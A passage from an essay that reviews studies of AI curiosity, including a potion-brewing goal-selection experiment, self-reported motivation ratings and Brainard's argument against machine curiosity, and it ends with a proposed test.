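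An agent with no interest in learning for its own sake could pass this test, because opening a file that would finish the job is useful anyway. The experiment therefore mainly measures attention to unexpected information. Failing is stronger evidence about curiosity than passing, since an agent that ignores something both surprising and useful seems unlikely to look into things that are only surprising. But the models date from 2025, and the large effect of extra reasoning suggests that the strongest agents of late 2026 could do considerably better.

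### Choosing goals when nothing depends on them

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed which two or four ingredients to add and in what order. Learning the recipes earned no money or course credit. An unannounced test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones.

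People typically worked out one recipe after another and then went back over them in turn. They succeeded in making their chosen potion on 40% of turns and got 64% of the answers right when tested on the six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly throughout. Most of the models repeated the same choice more often than people did, and asking the models to reason step by step or to act like a human participant changed little.

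Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, learning nearly all six recipes and practising them in cycles as the human players did, although its choices were less varied than theirs. Its weights were fixed, like those of the other models, which is further evidence that fixed weights do not prevent broad exploration.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 behaved as we would expect of agents that value success but not learning. But a model could reasonably have assumed that the goal was to make as many potions as possible, in which case repeating a known recipe is the best strategy. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling players that success does not count and seeing whether they still look for new recipes.

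### Reports of interest

Models also describe some tasks as interesting. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. When the models were asked again, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the first set. Ratings of interest, challenge and value tended to rise and fall together. Programming tasks scored high, and counting to a billion scored low.

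The ratings were related to the models' behavior. When a model had to choose between two tasks in a separate session, the task it consistently chose had scored about 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better answers, as judged by another language model (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41).

These choices committed the models to no work, since the researchers stopped each session before the model began the task. A model may also give high ratings to the kinds of task it does well, which would link ratings to performance even if motivation had no effect.

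Instructions that promised $1,000, threatened punishment or offered encouragement reliably raised the models' ratings of their own motivation, but the effects on effort and quality varied from model to model. Telling a model that its task was pointless lowered both its rating and the quality of its work. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. They may have learned from human writing which activities people find appealing.

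The models in this study are from the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones may differ. A high rating for interest is evidence of curiosity only if the model also makes an extra effort to learn something, which none of the experiments tested.

### Brainard's argument

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2023), Brainard argued that systems such as ChatGPT could not be curious. Brainard defines curiosity as a motivation to gain knowledge, understanding or something similar. ChatGPT learned a great deal in training, but it pursued nothing unless a person told it to. It may have reflected the preferences of the people who built it and wrote its training text, but those preferences did not matter to it. Brainard also holds that it does not matter to AI models whether they learn.

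Brainard does not claim this is true of every possible machine. Many animals are curious without being especially intelligent, so Brainard sees no reason to expect models to become curious just because they become more capable.

Some of the argument is weak. Brainard cites ChatGPT's statement that it had no preferences, but training influences a model's statements about itself, and Nahum and colleagues got reports of plenty of interest from their models. Neither kind of statement is strong evidence. It also matters little that people start the process. A person may begin reading about volcanoes because a teacher told them to and then become curious about something the teacher never mentioned.

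Brainard also discusses a useful test from the philosopher Lani Watson: we should not usually call someone curious about a subject if they turn down freely available information about it. Engländer and colleagues' agents came close to doing that, since they could have opened the file with a single command. But if they never noticed the file, they did not turn it down.

Better evidence against Brainard would come from an agent that looked for information nobody had asked for. Researchers could give an agent an ordinary task in a folder with two files unrelated to the task, one containing records with an unfamiliar pattern and the other random digits. A curious agent should sometimes spend a few steps on the records, lose interest once it had worked out the pattern, and soon give up on the digits. It should also leave both files alone when reading them would take too many steps.

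If an agent did this in many unfamiliar settings, it would be pursuing knowledge without being told to. Brainard could still say that the knowledge did not matter to the agent. But people call octopuses and rats curious in large part because of similar behaviour, so Brainard would need a reason to treat the agent differently. One possible reason is that a language model was trained on a great deal of writing by and about curious people and might be imitating them, which is not a concern with an octopus.
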